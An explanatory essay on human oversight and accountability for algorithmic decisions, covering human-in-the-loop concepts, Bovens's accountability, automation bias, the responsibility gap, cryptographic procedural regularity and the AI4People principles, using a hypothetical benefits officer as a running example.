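# Human oversight and accountability in AI ethics frameworks, and the objection that human reviewers have too little power

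## What it means to put a person in charge of an algorithmic decision

Human oversight is any arrangement by which people monitor, correct, overrule or stop an automated system. Interest in it grew during the 2010s, as public agencies and companies came to rely on software that scores or sorts people, such as applicants for credit, defendants awaiting sentence and families claiming benefits. Between 2016 and 2019, a series of academic papers and official guidelines argued that people must keep control of such decisions and answer for them. Legislators then wrote this idea into law, usually by requiring that a person be able to review or overrule the machine's output. Critics replied that the reviewer often has too little information, time or authority to change anything.

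Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "a human in the loop", which people use for quite different arrangements. A hypothetical case helps distinguish them. An algorithm sends a benefits officer 100 recommendations in a seven-hour day, each to pay or stop a claim. Without breaks or interruptions, she has 4.2 minutes for each. Her agency chose the system, set the daily number of recommendations and wrote her instructions.

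### Advice, decisions and command

If an officer must sign before anything happens to a claim, the algorithm's output is advice and the decision is formally hers. If the system instead stops payments overnight and she can only restore them the next morning, the algorithm has made the decision and she reviews it afterwards, much as in an appeal. This distinction can mean little in practice if she signs recommendations without reading them, which is usually called rubber-stamping. If she signs 100 recommendations this way, claimants get the same outcomes as they would from a fully automated system, although the agency's records show 100 human decisions.

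An officer who must sign every claim is a human in the loop, because she takes part in each decision before it takes effect. She would be a human on the loop if the system paid and stopped claims by itself while she monitored it and could intervene, for example by freezing a batch of stops that looked wrong. Neither role gives her a say in whether the agency should use an algorithm to stop claims at all. The person who decides that is in command, and in this example is probably the agency's director or a minister.

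One source of the demand for a "human in command" is the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of employers, trade unions and other groups. In the EESC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), its rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, said that people should command "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives", and that she did not mean technical control alone. She seems to have used the phrase more loosely elsewhere. According to Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, she wanted people to take high-risk decisions, possibly with a machine's help, and would let machines take others if a person "in command" could explain the reasons. Explaining a system's reasons is a different power from deciding whether to use it. The term now generally means the power to decide on use, as it does in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for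 trustworthy AI* (2019), where an expert group listed it beside "human in the loop" and "human on the loop".

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase "in the loop" to three fields: aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person's responses become training data. The benefits officer may be doing all three jobs at once. When she changes a "stop" to a "pay", she protects a claimant and authorises a payment, and if the agency passes her corrections to the software's supplier, she also labels an example for the next version. The supplier could be satisfied with her labels even if she gave claimants very little protection.

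*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition of oversight as something an organisation sets up deliberately, by assigning people to it, training them and giving them a defined place. Those people monitor the system and intervene, which they can do only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough influence to change it. The framework also distinguishes levels of oversight. The officer correcting one claim exercises real-time oversight. An analyst who notices over several weeks that the system stops far more claims in one district, and has it retrained, exercises systemic oversight, while compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. An officer who sees one file at a time might review every one carefully and still miss the pattern across the district.

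### Having to answer for a decision

The person who controls a decision is not necessarily the one accountable for it. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, complained that "accountability" had become a dustbin for good intentions. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defines it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge that conduct, and the actor may face consequences. The possibility of consequences is enough, whether or not any follow. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because it leaves room for ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but can still be very effective in securing redress.

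Suppose the officer stops a claim and the claimant goes to an administrative court. The agency is the actor and the court is the forum. The agency has to give reasons for the stop, and the judge can ask why the algorithm flagged this claim and can set the decision aside. All the elements of accountability are present. But if the agency can reply only that the score was high, it has given the court some information but has hardly justified its conduct.

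It may be less obvious who the actor should be. Analysts chose the data, a manager set the threshold for a "stop", a committee approved the purchase, and the officer signed. This is the problem of many hands, and Bovens describes four ways forums deal with it. They can hold the organisation accountable as a body, hold the person at the top accountable, hold any member accountable for the conduct of the whole, or judge each individual by his or her own contribution. He thinks the last is morally the most adequate, but it requires the facts that outsiders find hardest to establish. An agency that produces the officer's signature whenever a stop goes wrong encourages the forum to skip that inquiry and treat the whole decision as hers.

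People often say "accountable" when they mean morally responsible. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or praise, which depends on what she knew and could control. An officer who stops a valid claim out of spite is morally responsible even if nobody ever asks her about it, while a minister may have to answer to parliament for a wrongful stop she had no means of knowing about. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* draws a related distinction between accountability as a virtue, which we praise in officials, and accountability as a mechanism, through which a forum can call them to account. A conscientious officer has the virtue whether or not anyone can question her.

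Legal liability means exposure to a remedy or penalty under the law. An accountability process can end in liability, since the forums Bovens lists include courts, along with political, administrative, professional and social forums. But an agency may pay compensation in a settlement without explaining anything, and an auditor may get a full explanation from an agency that faces no liability. Transparency also falls short of accountability, because when an agency publishes its source code, nobody in particular has to examine the code or judge the agency by it. Bovens considers openness only a prerequisite for accountability.

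He also separates accountability from control. Orders, budgets and laws steer conduct in advance, without anyone having to justify their actions to a forum. The officer's power to override the algorithm's recommendation is control in this sense. It may save a claimant's payments, but it does not oblige the agency to explain itself to the claimant.

### Why supervising a machine is difficult

An officer with full power to override an algorithm may still not do so when she should. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what it misses, without enough independent checking. Skitka, in *Automation*, a research report for NASA, divides the resulting errors into omission and commission. A person makes an error of omission when she overlooks a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. For example, an officer might approve a claim the algorithm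 recommends paying, without noticing that the file contains two incompatible addresses. A person makes an error of commission when she follows the aid without checking other information, or against what that information shows. An officer would make this error if she stopped a claim because the algorithm reported a missing payslip that was in the file.

In one of Skitka's flight simulations, some students had an aid that announced 94% of events. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students with no aid missed 0.18. Yet the aided students did better over all 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. An agency that looked only at such totals would be right that the aid improved overall performance, but it would overlook that the losses fall on the people whose cases the aid gets wrong.

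*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) traces this problem to the job itself rather than to the character or training of the person doing it. Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial process plants. By an irony she meant a result that is the opposite of what one would expect; *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) restates it as a solution that makes the problem worse. Designers automate because they think the operator is unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

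But skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may have lost much of his skill. He takes over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also becomes harder to recall without use and feedback. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. She concluded that the most successful systems, those that rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training that person.

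Bainbridge argued that an operator told to check a computer's decisions has been given "an impossible task". The organisation installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and now asks the operator to confirm that it is doing the job well. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, faster and by more exact criteria, the person cannot follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. And if the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whose answer should prevail when the two differ. For someone to check the details, she argued, the computer would have to decide by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if that made it less efficient.

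Only part of this applies to a benefits office. Bainbridge drew on studies in which even motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. The officer, by contrast, handles a fresh claim every few minutes and can safely pause to think. The argument about skill applies more readily. After three years of approving recommendations, she may not have assessed a claim from scratch in that time, and a colleague who joined last month never has. She also gets poor feedback, since she may learn that she wrongly stopped a claim only if the claimant appeals. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. An officer who assessed all 100 claims independently would be in much the same position, and the algorithm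 would save her agency little.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the irony now extends to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on a user's behalf and ask for approval along the way. Users get so many requests that they stop attending to what they approve. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is still early, as they acknowledge, but the job's structure is recognisably the one Bainbridge described.

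### Four reasons for wanting a person there

If supervision is this difficult, one may ask why anybody insists on it. Bainbridge mentioned cost, since some tasks are not worth automating, and the public's refusal to accept high-risk systems with no human component. Arguments about decisions on individual people usually rest on one or more of these reasons:

- A person may catch errors. The algorithm has matched the claimant with someone else of the same name, and the officer notices that the dates of birth differ.
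- A person may fit the decision to the individual. The data are correct and the claimant did miss the deadline, but she was in hospital, and the rule leaves room for a good excuse.
- A person may show respect for the one whom the decision affects. On this view a claimant about to lose her income should be able to put her case to someone who can understand it, even if the outcome stays the same.
- A person may answer for the result, by giving reasons to a forum and facing its judgement.

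Oversight can succeed at one of these and fail at another. A back-office team could correct every mistaken identity without giving any claimant a hearing. An officer might listen carefully to everyone and then confirm each recommendation, including the wrong ones. Discretion can also reduce accuracy if officers make exceptions for claimants who plead well and overlook those who do not. A second algorithm might find errors better than any officer could, which would weaken the first reason for employing an officer but not the others.

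Of the reasons for putting a person in charge, answerability is perhaps the easiest to confuse with error-catching, because someone who must account for her work might be expected to check it properly. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested a similar idea on airline pilots in simulated flights and found that making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and were less likely to err, but the researchers found this only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. So an agency cannot assume that putting the officer's name on the decision letter will improve the decisions.

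The reason for requiring human review also affects what counts as evidence that it works. Gaube and colleagues assess oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe. By that measure, an officer who listens to claimants but changes no outcomes achieves nothing, unless being judged by a machine is itself a harm. Someone who values review mainly as a form of respect would count it as one.

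### Why the questions became urgent around 2016

By 2016, engineers had known about Bainbridge's ironies for three decades, but public attention to algorithms that judged individual citizens was new. That April the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In May the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts consulted to predict reoffending. Among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had marked black defendants as higher risk at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

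The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled on the same product in July, in *State v. Loomis*. It allowed judges to consider the score at sentencing, provided that the score did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings about its limits. The court relied on the judge to do roughly what the benefits officer has to do, which is to read a recommendation, bear its weaknesses in mind and depart from it where the case requires. On 22 September the EESC's bureau decided to prepare its own opinion on artificial intelligence. The committee adopted that opinion, with its call for people to stay in command, the following May.

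## Accountability as tracing harm to someone responsible: the 2016 map of algorithm ethics

The EESC wanted people to stay in command of artificial intelligence. While it was preparing its opinion, five researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute published *The ethics of algorithms* (Mittelstadt, Allo and colleagues, 2016), a survey of what can go wrong when organisations hand decisions to algorithms. It sorts the problems found in the academic literature into six concerns. One is traceability, the ability to find the cause of an algorithmic harm and the people responsible for it. This is the concern closest to accountability, because a forum cannot question anyone until it knows who is responsible.

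The survey covers algorithms whose behaviour people find hard to predict, or whose reasoning they find hard to explain afterwards. It leaves out those that automate routine work, for instance in factories. It would include a benefits algorithm that learned from past claims how to score new ones, but not a program that multiplies hours worked by an hourly rate. The six concerns follow from what such algorithms do. They turn data into evidence for a conclusion, the conclusion prompts an action, and the complexity of the process makes it hard to say who is responsible for the effects. Mittelstadt and colleagues call the result a "prescriptive map", but it prescribes a way of organising the debate, not whether an agency should put a person in charge.

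### Six concerns in one benefits office

Inconclusive evidence is the problem that a statistical pattern may not justify acting against an individual. Suppose that 30 of every 100 claimants who moved house three times in a year received too much money, against 5 of every 100 other claimants. The algorithm has found a real pattern, but if the agency stops payments to everyone who moved three times, it will be wrong about 70 of every 100 people.

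Evidence is inscrutable when nobody can see how the data led to the conclusion. The officer's screen shows "stop" and a score of 0.83, and neither she nor the claimant can find out what produced that result. Evidence is misguided when the data were poor. If inspectors spent most of their time in two districts, they will have found most of their overpayments there, and an algorithm that learns from their records will partly learn where inspectors used to go.

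Sound evidence can still lead to an unfair outcome. The algorithm might correctly pick out claimants who missed a deadline, most of whom have a disability that makes forms hard to complete. Stopping their payments follows the rule, but the losses fall mainly on disabled people. Mittelstadt and colleagues use "transformative effects" to mean changes in how people see and organise the world, which can threaten autonomy and privacy. Claimants might put off moving because they have heard that it raises their risk score, and officials might come to think of a family as a risk level.

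The officer can help with some of this, for example by telephoning the woman who moved three times and asking why. But she cannot tell from single files that the training data reflect the inspectors' habits, or that most of the people losing money are disabled. An agency that answers all six concerns by pointing to its reviewer is therefore relying on her to catch problems she cannot see.

### Why cause and blame are hard to find

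Traceability applies to all the other concerns, because whichever one causes harm, somebody has to find out what happened before anyone can put it right or answer for it. Suppose the agency wrongly stops a woman's payments for six weeks. The fault may lie in her record, the data the algorithm learned from, the threshold for stopping payments, or code that the supplier took from elsewhere and never examined. It may also lie in a combination of these, each harmless by itself.

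Developers can also keep revising an algorithm after its release, as Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues point out in *The Ethics of Algorithms*, a 2021 update of the map. Revisions can improve the algorithm, but they can make it harder to trace what it did in the past. If the woman appeals in March, the version that scored her claim in January may no longer exist.

An investigator can find the cause of a harm and still not know who is responsible. They might find that the threshold was too low, but that the manager set it using a test the analysts had run on incomplete data. The records office that supplied the data might have included a warning that nobody passed on. This is the problem of many hands, and it existed in public administration long before computers. A learning system makes the problem harder because the system itself cannot be blamed, and none of the people involved may have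 foreseen what it would do.

### The responsibility gap

Mittelstadt and colleagues draw on Matthias (2004) for that last difficulty. *The responsibility gap* starts from the principle that we can fairly hold someone responsible only for what she controls. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives.

The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the manual, which specifies how the machine will behave. The operator is responsible for what she does with the machine if it behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The manual can be implicit. Everyone knows what candles do, so someone who burns down his house with one is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

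A machine that learns while it operates upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since delivery. The delay was not necessarily a defect, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. The operator could not have predicted the delay. Nobody had enough control over the lift to be fairly held responsible, and Matthias calls such cases the responsibility gap.

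Responsibility depends largely on what a person has to control. Perhaps nobody controlled this particular delay, but somebody decided to install a lift that learns. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate matter and doubts that a safe alternative would always have been available. His case is strongest for tasks that no simple, checkable program can do, such as steering a vehicle on Mars. It is weaker for assessing benefit claims, which officials did for decades without learning systems. An agency that could have used fixed rules, or frozen its model between reviews, has largely created its own responsibility gap.

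Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together, though someone can have one without the other. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide his responsibility gap into at least four gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and the active duty to prevent harm. If everyone in the woman's case acted reasonably on what they knew, there may be a gap in culpability, but not necessarily in public accountability, because a court can still require the agency to explain the stop and pay her back.

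In a footnote on a system that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images, Matthias dismisses an obvious way to close the gap, which is to have a person check each output and take responsibility for it. He argues that the machine is meant for places with no experienced pathologist, and that nobody would need it if an expert could always be there to check it. More generally, he holds that supervision is impossible when the machine has an informational advantage over the operator, or when it works too fast and with too many variables for anyone to control it in real time.

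Mittelstadt and colleagues repeat these two conditions in their most direct statement about human oversight. They add that we should distinguish oversight that is technically infeasible from oversight that fails for practical reasons, such as a lack of expertise, access or resources. The benefits officer's difficulties are mostly practical. Her agency set the daily number of claims, and it could give her more time for each by hiring more staff. So the map describes when oversight can work, but it contains no rule that a person must review every decision.

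### Naming someone in advance

Other proposals from those years tried to establish who was responsible before anything went wrong. In 2016 a group that included Nicholas Diakopoulos, a scholar of computational journalism, wrote *Principles for Accountable Algorithms* for FAT/ML, a research community on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. The group started from the premise that some person is always ultimately responsible for a decision that an algorithm makes or informs, so "the algorithm did it" is no excuse, even when the system learned the behaviour by itself.

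The five principles are responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness. Responsibility means that an organisation should give outsiders a visible way to seek redress and designate someone inside to fix problems promptly. The benefits agency would have to print the name of a person or office on its letters, and that person or office would have to get wrongly stopped payments restored.

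This avoids Matthias's problem because the organisation assigns the duty of repair beforehand, just as a landlord must mend a boiler whoever broke it. No one has to work out afterwards who had control. But naming a person does not give her control. If the agency names a junior official who cannot change the threshold or order a repayment, she may become what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent.

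Diakopoulos also argued that organisations should publish information about the people involved in a system, its data, its model and its inferences, and should disclose that they are using an algorithm. Without that last disclosure, a claimant may not know that a score exists and can hardly contest it.

### Proving that an agency followed its own rule

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that publishing a program's source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Most people cannot read source code, and experts often struggle to predict from it what a program will do. With machine learning, the code may show only how the system learns, not the rule it derives from the data to score claimants. Agencies may also have good reasons for secrecy, since publishing the rule for selecting tax audits would help people who cheat. A citizen who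 has read the rule may still not know whether the agency applied it to her or an official singled her out on a whim.

They aim for what they call procedural regularity, meaning that an authority announces a set of rules and applies them consistently. They want systems that let outsiders verify this even while the rules stay secret. In a shorter account, *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), they recommend thinking in terms of invariants, facts about a program that hold whatever data it receives. For example, an agency might want to establish that no recommendation depends on a claimant's nationality. Overseers can then concentrate on the facts they need, and designers can make those facts checkable.

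The proof relies on two tools from cryptography. A commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope left on a table. To commit to a rule R, the agency combines it with a long random number r and runs both through a function H, which yields a short string of characters, H(R, r). Nobody can work back from the string to the rule. Nor can the agency later produce a different rule that gives the same string, except by solving a problem that is practically impossible. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For the benefits agency, the procedure would run roughly as follows:

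1. Before it handles any claims, the agency publishes its commitment to the rule, H(R, r).
2. When a claim arrives, the agency commits to the claimant's data x with another random number s, and publishes H(x, s). It gives x and s to the claimant, who can confirm that the envelope contains her own file.
3. The agency applies the rule and gets a recommendation y. Along with y, it issues a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a rule and a file that match the two published commitments, and that this rule applied to this file gives y.
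4. The claimant, or anyone helping her, runs a public program that checks the proof. Because every proof refers to the same commitment H(R, r), the agency cannot use one rule for her and another for her neighbour.
5. If a court wants to judge the rule itself, it can order the agency to hand over R and r in confidence, and can check them against the string that the agency published at the start.

In the 1980s, cryptographers found a general method for the proof in step 3. They translate the statement into a puzzle, such as colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. The translation ensures that the agency can solve the puzzle if it knows a suitable rule and file, and that the puzzle has no solution if the statement is false. The agency colours the map and covers every region. The checker picks a border, and the agency uncovers the regions on either side, which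 must have different colours. The agency then swaps the colours at random, covers the map again, and lets the checker pick another border. Since the colours change each time, the checker learns only that the two regions differed.

If the agency is cheating, at least one border is wrong. On a map with 1,000 borders, the checker has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a wrong border in each round, so the chance that a cheating agency goes undetected for 10,000 rounds is less than 1 in 20,000. The map for a real benefits rule would be far larger, but newer methods need much less work.

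Random selection requires an extra step, because the agency could repeat the draw of claimants for inspection until it got the person it wanted. To prevent this, it can commit to a secret number in advance and combine it with one that somebody else generates in public afterwards, so that neither side can steer the result. Kroll and colleagues show how the United States could use these tools to redesign its diversity visa lottery.

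This would help with traceability. If the agency had to publish a new commitment whenever it changed the model, it could not later pretend that the March version had scored a claim in January. The proof also means that outsiders don't have to take a supplier's word. Kroll and colleagues describe a radiation machine that regulators approved based on the manufacturer's claims. Its faulty software led to six accidents and three deaths.

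But as they acknowledge, procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy. An agency could prove that it had applied a cruel rule to everyone. The proof also does not show that the data are true. If a clerk failed to record the claimant's payslip, the agency could still prove that it had processed the inaccurate file correctly. And where an officer signs each recommendation, the proof covers only the recommendation, not what she did with it. The agency could have valid proofs for all 100 of a day's recommendations even if she signed every one without reviewing it.

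### Seeing a fault without being able to change it

A more basic objection applies to any proposal that relies on making systems visible. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) question the assumption that people who can see a system can also know how it works and govern it. One of the ten limitations of transparency they list is that it can be disconnected from power. Suppose the benefits agency publishes its threshold, along with a memo showing that it chose a low one to save money. Claimants now know why they are losing their income. If the agency changes nothing, they have gained very little, and some may conclude that protest is useless. Cryptographic proof is open to the same objection, since a claimant who checks it may only confirm that the agency followed the rule that mistreated her.

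Ananny and Crawford also doubt that the inside of the software is the right place to look. They recommend examining the whole system of people and technology in which an algorithm works. In the benefits office, this would include the savings target and the daily quota of claims, which aren't in the source code.

Theorists of accountability can reply that they never thought visibility was enough. For Bovens, openness only supplies the forum with material. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) similarly argue in *Transparent to whom?* that algorithmic accountability requires a critical audience. Kroll and colleagues likewise present their methods as a way to produce evidence for later review. An administrative judge with the power to set the decision aside could decide the case on the same memo that left claimants helpless.

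This is a good defence of accountability, but making it means conceding most of what Ananny and Crawford say about transparency. The power to change the outcome has to come from something other than transparency, usually law, and technical ingenuity cannot supply it. The judge's power may also be narrow. She can restore one woman's payments while the agency keeps applying the same threshold to everyone who did not appeal. Changing the threshold would take a body with authority over the whole system, such as a regulator that can act on an audit.

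### What the 2021 update kept and added

When Tsamados and colleagues revised the map, they kept all six concerns and the same understanding of which algorithms matter. Two of the original five researchers, Taddeo and Floridi, worked on the revision. The team searched four databases for work published between November 2016 and March 2020 and found 4,891 papers, many of them purely technical. They read 180 in full, kept 118, and added 37 other articles and books.

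Tsamados and colleagues mainly add remedies. For opaque systems, these include standard data sheets like those that accompany electronic components, tools for testing and auditing, and assessments of an algorithm's likely impact. Some explanations describe the whole model, while others are tailored to a particular person's needs. A claimant probably wants to know what she could correct in her file, which a general description of the model may not tell her. The paper also says that transparency can help or hinder ethical practice, and warns against making it an end in itself. Too much information can overwhelm people, and those with better digital skills can more easily use it to manipulate the system.

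Tsamados and colleagues also give more attention to the people who work with algorithms. Because an algorithm's output looks objective, officials can fall into automation bias or even shirk part of their responsibility for the decision. An official can do this without being dishonest, just by assuming that the score must be right. They also discuss "agency laundering", in which people or organisations distance themselves from morally suspect actions by blaming the algorithm. A benefits agency would be doing this if it told a claimant that the system had stopped her payments, even though people had bought the system and set its threshold.

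The 2016 map discusses Floridi's proposal to address the responsibility gap by detaching responsibility from intention and blame. Everyone in the network that produced a harm would share responsibility for it by default, much as strict liability can make a person liable without being at fault. The purpose is to correct the mistake and make everyone involved more careful, rather than to punish. The analysts, the manager, the purchasing committee and the officer would all have a duty to help put the woman's case right, without anyone having to prove which of them was at fault. The woman might get her money back sooner, but the officer would share responsibility for a threshold she could not change, unless she could show why the default should not apply to her.

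## Human control as an ethical principle: the 2018 principles and the EU guidelines

The Oxford researchers who drew the 2016 map classified what can go wrong with algorithms but took no position on who should control them. In February 2018 AI4People, a project of the European institute Atomium-EISMD, brought together 12 experts to advise on what they called a "Good AI Society". Luciano Floridi, one of the five Oxford researchers, chaired the committee. That November, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) set out five principles and 20 recommendations in *AI4People*. They argued that people should keep the power to decide which decisions they hand to machines. This principle does not require a person to check each decision, so an agency could meet it while letting an algorithm stop benefit payments by itself.

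### From 47 principles to five

By 2018 so many organisations had published principles for artificial intelligence that the committee compared six existing documents rather than writing another set from scratch. The documents came from a conference at Asilomar in California, a forum at the University of Montreal, the engineering association IEEE, an ethics group that advises the European Commission, a committee of the British House of Lords, and the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, academics and civil society groups.

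In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) count 47 principles across the six documents. They leave out five of the 23 Asilomar principles, which concerned the practicalities of research, and five of the Partnership's eight tenets, which concerned its own aims as an organisation. Of the 47, 18 came from Asilomar, so a single conference supplied more than a third.

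The committee then sorted the 47 principles under four headings long used in medical ethics. Beneficence means doing good and non-maleficence means not doing harm. Autonomy is a patient's right to make decisions about her own treatment, and justice concerns the fair distribution of resources, such as access to experimental drugs. Floridi and colleagues found that these headings suited AI surprisingly well, though they thought a fifth was missing.

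Grouping principles under one heading can make documents look more alike than they are. The Asilomar principle on control says that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". The House of Lords committee wrote that nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings. Taken alone, the Asilomar principle would allow a government to let a weapon pick its own targets, which the Lords' principle would forbid. Floridi and Cowls count both as autonomy in their synthesis, though they acknowledge that the documents often use similar terms to mean different things.

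### The argument for explicability

The missing principle is explicability. Floridi and colleagues define it as both intelligibility (an answer to "how does it work?") and accountability (an answer to "who is responsible for the way it works?").

Their argument for adding it begins with the comparison to medicine. They ask whether people are the patients who receive AI as a treatment or the doctors who prescribe it, and answer that it depends on which people one means. A small fraction of humanity designs the technology, which is changing daily life for almost everyone else. Most of those affected cannot see how it works, and sometimes even experts cannot.

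They then argue that people need explicability in order to apply the other four principles. Nobody can tell whether a system is doing good or harm without understanding its effects. People deciding whether to hand a decision to a machine have to know how it would act in their place. And people can hold someone accountable for an unjust outcome only if they have some idea of why it happened.

There is a reasonable case for making this a separate principle, even if its value lies mostly in serving the others. One might object that medical ethics already covers it under informed consent, usually thought of as part of autonomy, since a patient cannot properly consent to an operation that nobody has explained to her. But informed consent protects people who have a choice. A claimant whose agency has adopted an algorithm may have none, and she still needs an explanation so that she can appeal.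 A patient can also rely to some extent on her doctor's professional duties. Floridi and colleagues recommend that the AI professions develop codes of conduct like those of doctors and lawyers, which suggests that they did not think an equivalent yet existed.

An agency can answer one of these two questions without answering the other, in which case it has met only half of the principle. For example, a supplier might publish a contract that explains exactly how its scores are produced but makes nobody responsible for them, or a minister might accept full responsibility for a system that no one in her department can explain.

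The second question is about responsibility for the way the system works, and the benefits officer has hardly any. She is responsible for her signature, while the people who built, bought and configured the system are responsible for how it works. If the agency responds to a complaint by naming the officer, it tells the claimant who signed but does not answer the question. Even naming the people responsible for the system would not give the claimant the kind of forum that Bovens requires.

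### Deciding to delegate

People who adopt AI willingly give up some of their power to decide, whereas patients usually lose their autonomy involuntarily, for instance when an illness leaves them unable to make decisions. Floridi and colleagues see nothing wrong with giving up this power willingly in itself. They propose a "decide-to-delegate" model, in which people always keep the power to decide which decisions to take themselves. People may delegate a decision when an overriding reason, such as efficacy, outweighs the loss of control. Any delegation should remain "overridable in principle", as when a pilot can turn off the autopilot and regain full control of the aeroplane.

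This differs from the override that an agency gives its reviewers. When the benefits officer changes a "stop" to a "pay", she corrects one output and the system moves on to the next claim. The pilot has ended the delegation, which only the director or a minister can do in the benefits office. An agency could therefore satisfy the principle without letting the officer overrule anything, provided that the director could withdraw the system. It could also let her overrule the system on any claim and still breach the principle, if a ten-year contract prevented anyone from withdrawing the system.

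The words "in principle" make the test fairly easy to pass. If the agency dismissed most of its assessors once the algorithm was running, the director could still switch the system off, but too few people would be left to assess claims. Floridi and colleagues warn that losing human skill in fields such as diagnosis and aviation could be dangerous if an AI system malfunctioned, but they raise this in a discussion of jobs and do not connect it to the power to take decisions back. To keep that power in practice, the agency would have to go on paying people to practise work it had automated. Bainbridge reached a similar conclusion about industrial plants.

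### Who holds the choice in the benefits office

Floridi and colleagues write about the power "we" retain and the power "we" delegate. In the benefits office, "we" could mean at least three parties. The agency chose to use the algorithm and can stop using it. The officer works with the algorithm because of that choice, which she may have opposed. The claimant probably learned about the algorithm only when her payments stopped.

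In medicine, autonomy belongs to the patient. Her nearest equivalent here is the claimant, but the agency decides to delegate. The claimant cannot take her claim to a competitor, and if she needs the income, she cannot sensibly refuse to be assessed at all. As the principle moved from medicine to AI, autonomy seems to have passed from the person affected to whoever adopts the system.

A defender might reply that claimants didn't choose their assessors before computers either, and that in public administration the public makes this choice through a legislature and a minister. This is a fair reply, but it means the principle protects the public's choice rather than the individual's. A claimant who objects to the algorithm can be outvoted by people who will never claim a benefit, whereas a patient can refuse an operation even if everyone else would accept it.

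Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that society does not distribute the capacity to decide equally, and they leave the consequences to the principle of justice. Under that principle they discuss discrimination, the sharing of benefits, and threats to institutions such as social insurance, but they do not say who should gain a larger share of the power to delegate.

### In the loop, on the loop and afterwards

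Floridi and colleagues also describe the risks of delegating badly. As machines take over tasks, people may not need to be in or on the loop, which can let a society attempt more than it otherwise could. But people may also hand over important decisions that should have stayed at least partly under human supervision. They then become less able to monitor the system, and less able to prevent or redress the harm it does (the "post loop" ability). Floridi and colleagues warn that harms may accumulate and become entrenched as machines take on more functions.

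An officer who can restore a claimant's payments the morning after a wrongful stop still has some control of this last kind. The agency could lose that control without anyone deciding to give it up. If the agency kept no record of why the system stopped each claim, the officer would have little basis for judging whether a stop was wrong. If the system also learned from its own past decisions, each wrongful stop would make similar ones look more normal, and after a few years the agency might struggle to identify the mistakes.

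The passage adds monitoring and error correction to the decide-to-delegate model. A director who can switch off the system but has no way to learn that it is failing will have no reason to switch it off. To use her power well, she needs other people to monitor the system and claimants who can get errors corrected.

### Institutions to stand behind the principle

Several of the 20 recommendations would provide those people and procedures, but none calls for an organisation to assign a reviewer to individual outputs.

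Floridi and colleagues also recommend assessing which tasks and decisions people should not hand to AI at all, with public participation and continuing dialogue between government, industry and civil society. For the benefits office, this might let claimants' organisations argue, before the agency bought any system, that no algorithm should be able to stop a family's only income. Of all the recommendations, this comes closest to giving claimants a part in the choice to delegate. However, they would contribute to the assessment without necessarily having a say in the final decision, and the recommendation leaves open whether the result would bind anyone.

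Others concern systems already in use. Floridi and colleagues call for audits to detect unwanted consequences such as unfair bias, and for a new EU agency to evaluate and supervise AI products scientifically, perhaps like the European Medicines Agency. They also want AI products to be monitored after release, as drugs are, and some parties to be required to report problems. An auditor with access to a year of claims could find patterns that the officer misses.

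The comparison with medicines has a weakness here, because a tablet's ingredients stay the same after approval, while an agency can lower the threshold for stopping payments in an afternoon. An evaluation before release would be a poor guide to the system that claimants face months later. Monitoring is therefore probably the more valuable half of the proposal for AI.

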